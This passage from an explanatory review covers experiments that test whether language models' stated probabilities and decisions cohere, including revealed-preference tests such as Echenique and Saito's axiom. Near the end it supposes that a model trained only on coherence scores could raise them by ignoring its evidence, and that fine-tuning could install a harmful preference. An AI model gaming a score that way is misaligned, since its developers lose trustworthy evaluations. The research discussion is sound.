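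Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, look for a model's belief about a case across several answers rather than treating any single answer as the belief. They gave nine models 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three domains: kidney disease, the party game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. They asked for a probability in some prompts and a decision in others. They then used a statistical model to try to explain all 16 answers with one hidden number per case, where a higher number always makes each positive answer more likely.

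For the most capable models, a belief inferred from one group of answers predicted the other group, ranking the outcomes of two cases correctly between 80 and 95 per cent of the time. It also predicted decisions in a domain that was not used to fit the statistical model. The written probability alone provided over 90 per cent of this predictive power for the best models. Weaker models' answers were much less predictable.

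Thirteen of the prompts asked for a decision, and twelve of these formed four sets of three equivalent prompts. A model might be told to act if the probability was above 20 per cent, or that missing the event was four times as bad as a false alarm, or that acting was a bet that gained four points if the event happened and lost one otherwise. For an agent that maximises expected value, all three mean acting when the probability is above 20 per cent. Smolin and Wilder estimated the threshold each model used. GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the strongest they tested, was close to the right threshold in every framing. Weaker models' thresholds varied with the framing, and were often higher when the prompt described a bet.

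Smolin and Wilder suggest that a weaker model may have a consistent degree of belief but convert it to a probability scale differently in each framing. The model would then resemble the agents in Zynda's example, whose beliefs were in the right order but on an unusual scale. Smolin and Wilder also acknowledge that the model's choices in the bets could reflect risk aversion instead of a mistake.

### Training a model to be coherent

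*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) separates two ways a model's decision can go wrong. The model can change its probability when given the costs, or it can choose an action that its own probability doesn't support. In one case, a student has passed none of nine courses. Unnecessary academic support costs 100, and failing to support a student who drops out costs 1,000, so support is the better choice if the probability of dropping out exceeds 100/(100 + 1,000), or about 9 per cent.

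One study tested six small models, with between 2 and 12 billion parameters, on 200 cases from 20 datasets. Each case appeared with five pairs of costs and in eight framings, such as buying insurance or placing a bet. Without special training or step-by-step reasoning, the models contradicted the probability in their own answer in a quarter to a half of decisions. They also changed that probability when the costs appeared, typically by about 0.2 beyond what random variation would explain. Savage's postulate P4 rules out this kind of influence of stakes on beliefs.

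The researchers then trained each model on its own earlier probability and the action it justified. They didn't show the model the true outcomes, so the training taught coherence but not accuracy. After training to give short answers, every model made fewer errors of both kinds. For five of the six, the rate of wrong actions on unfamiliar subjects was within three percentage points of the rate on familiar ones. Unfamiliar types of framing were harder, and the models still contradicted themselves in 16 to 43 per cent of those decisions. Training with written reasoning brought errors below 2 per cent for three of the larger models, but only in framings they had practised.

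In a second experiment, half of the prompts replaced one or both of the costs with an irrelevant detail. Without both costs, no action is justified, whatever the probability. Before training, models that gave short answers identified which costs, if any, were missing in only 11 to 43 per cent of cases. After training, five of the six did so at least 93 per cent of the time. A test of completeness would not detect this useful ability.

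### Belief and utility from choices alone

All these studies tell the model its chances or its costs, or ask for its beliefs. To test belief and utility together from choices alone, Andrews proposes a theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito (2015). The agent repeatedly divides a budget among tickets that each pay $1 in one state, at prices that change from one round to the next. Suppose it makes these purchases on two days:

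| Day | Price of rain ticket | Price of dry ticket | Rain tickets bought | Dry tickets bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 60 cents | 40 cents | 6 | 2 |
| Tuesday | 40 cents | 60 cents | 1 | 3 |

The purchases pass Afriat's test. On Monday the agent could have afforded Tuesday's tickets, but on Tuesday it couldn't have afforded Monday's, so there is no cycle. But the purchases don't fit expected utility if the agent values each extra dollar no more than the one before. Such an agent would buy more rain tickets than dry tickets on Monday, when rain tickets were more expensive, only if it thought the probability of rain was at least 0.6. It would buy more dry tickets than rain tickets on Tuesday, when dry tickets were more expensive, only if it thought the probability of dry weather was at least 0.6. The two probabilities must add up to 1, so no single belief fits both days.

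Echenique and Saito's axiom extends this reasoning to any number of purchases. We list pairs of payoffs, with the larger payoff first, so that each state appears as often in first place as in second, and so does each day. The unknown probabilities then cancel out. For each pair, we divide the price of the first ticket by that of the second, and the product of these ratios must not exceed 1. Here the pairs are Monday's 6 and 2 and Tuesday's 3 and 1, and the product is (60/40) × (60/40) = 2.25, so the purchases violate the axiom.

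Andrews measures the size of a violation by counting one payoff as larger than another only if it is still larger after being multiplied by a factor below 1. In the example, the violation disappears when the factor falls to ⅓, which gives a penalty of ⅔.

Andrews found no test of this kind on language models as of August 2026, and none appears to have been published since. Economists have run similar tests on people. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) analysed the choices of 154 people who divided money among three states, only one of which had a known probability. Twenty people's choices fitted some utility function exactly, but nobody's fitted expected utility exactly. For about 29 per cent of the 154, shrinking their budgets by at most a tenth removed the violations of expected utility. Since everyone in the study failed the exact test, the size of a language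 model's violation would be more informative than the fact that it failed.

*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner 2026) comes closest to testing language models against the theorems. It estimates beliefs and utilities together, but assumes expected utility instead of testing it. Helzner measures how reliably a model picks the option with the highest expected utility, on a scale that starts at 0 for random choice. Two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chose among insurance claims to investigate and among gambles like Ellsberg's. Each made 300 choices at each of five settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. On the gambles, GPT-4o's estimated sensitivity fell from 110 at the lowest temperature to 52 at the highest. Claude showed no clear trend on either task, although the study could have detected only a large one.

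Helzner's simulations are more relevant to the foundations. Even when the simulated agents maximised expected utility, their choices determined the sensitivity fairly precisely but provided little information about beliefs and utilities, because a change in one could make up for a change in the other. Anscombe and Aumann's theorem gives a reason to add choices with known chances, but adding them narrowed the estimates of utility by less than 1 per cent. Some beliefs and utilities can therefore be identifiable in principle but require far more data to estimate precisely than an experiment collects.

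### What a pass would show

If a model passes one of Andrews's tests, no further test of the same answers could show that it violates the standard being tested. Checks of individual axioms don't guarantee this. But a model can pass without having good beliefs or responding sensibly to prices. A model that treats every state as equally likely, whatever the evidence, has coherent probabilities. One that always buys equal numbers of rain and dry tickets passes Echenique and Saito's test at any prices, because its payoffs never form the balanced pairs that a violation requires. It might buy this way because it is extremely cautious or because it fails to read the prices. If developers used the scores as the only training signal, a model could improve its scores by ignoring its evidence.

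Andrews therefore proposes using the scores in addition to other training and evaluation, and stresses that a coherent model's beliefs and goals could both be terrible. A small demonstration by Buchanan and Foster shows that coherence reveals little about goals. They fine-tuned an open model to have whatever attitude to risk they specified, and its choices closely matched the target. The same method could presumably install a harmful preference just as coherently.

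It is also unclear whether the tests measure the coherence of the model or of a role it is playing. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the classical theory of revealed preference presumes a single agent choosing from explicit budgets. Andrews is unsure whether a model's probabilities should agree across roles, and so recommends fixing one role for each group of questions and testing consistency only within that group. This avoids faulting a model for playing an optimist in one conversation and a pessimist in another, but passing the test then shows only that the model plays each role consistently.

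Suppose a model gives rain a probability of 0.4 in one role and 0.6 in another, and is coherent within each role. A trader could buy a $1 rain ticket from the model in the first role for 40 cents and sell it to the model in the second for 60, making 20 cents whether or not it rains. Between two separate people this would be an ordinary disagreement, but a company that uses the model in both roles loses the 20 cents. The company therefore has reason to test consistency across roles as well, even if the model in the two roles isn't one agent in any deeper sense.

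Separate runs of a model can disagree even in the same role. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case several times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. Differences between the pieces of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the answers about a case. Probabilities stated after the same reasoning as a decision also predicted it better than those stated after different reasoning. One run still helped predict another, so neither the whole model nor a single run is clearly the right unit to treat as the agent. Many of these tests collect each answer in a fresh conversation, so they may count a disagreement between runs as an inconsistency in one agent.
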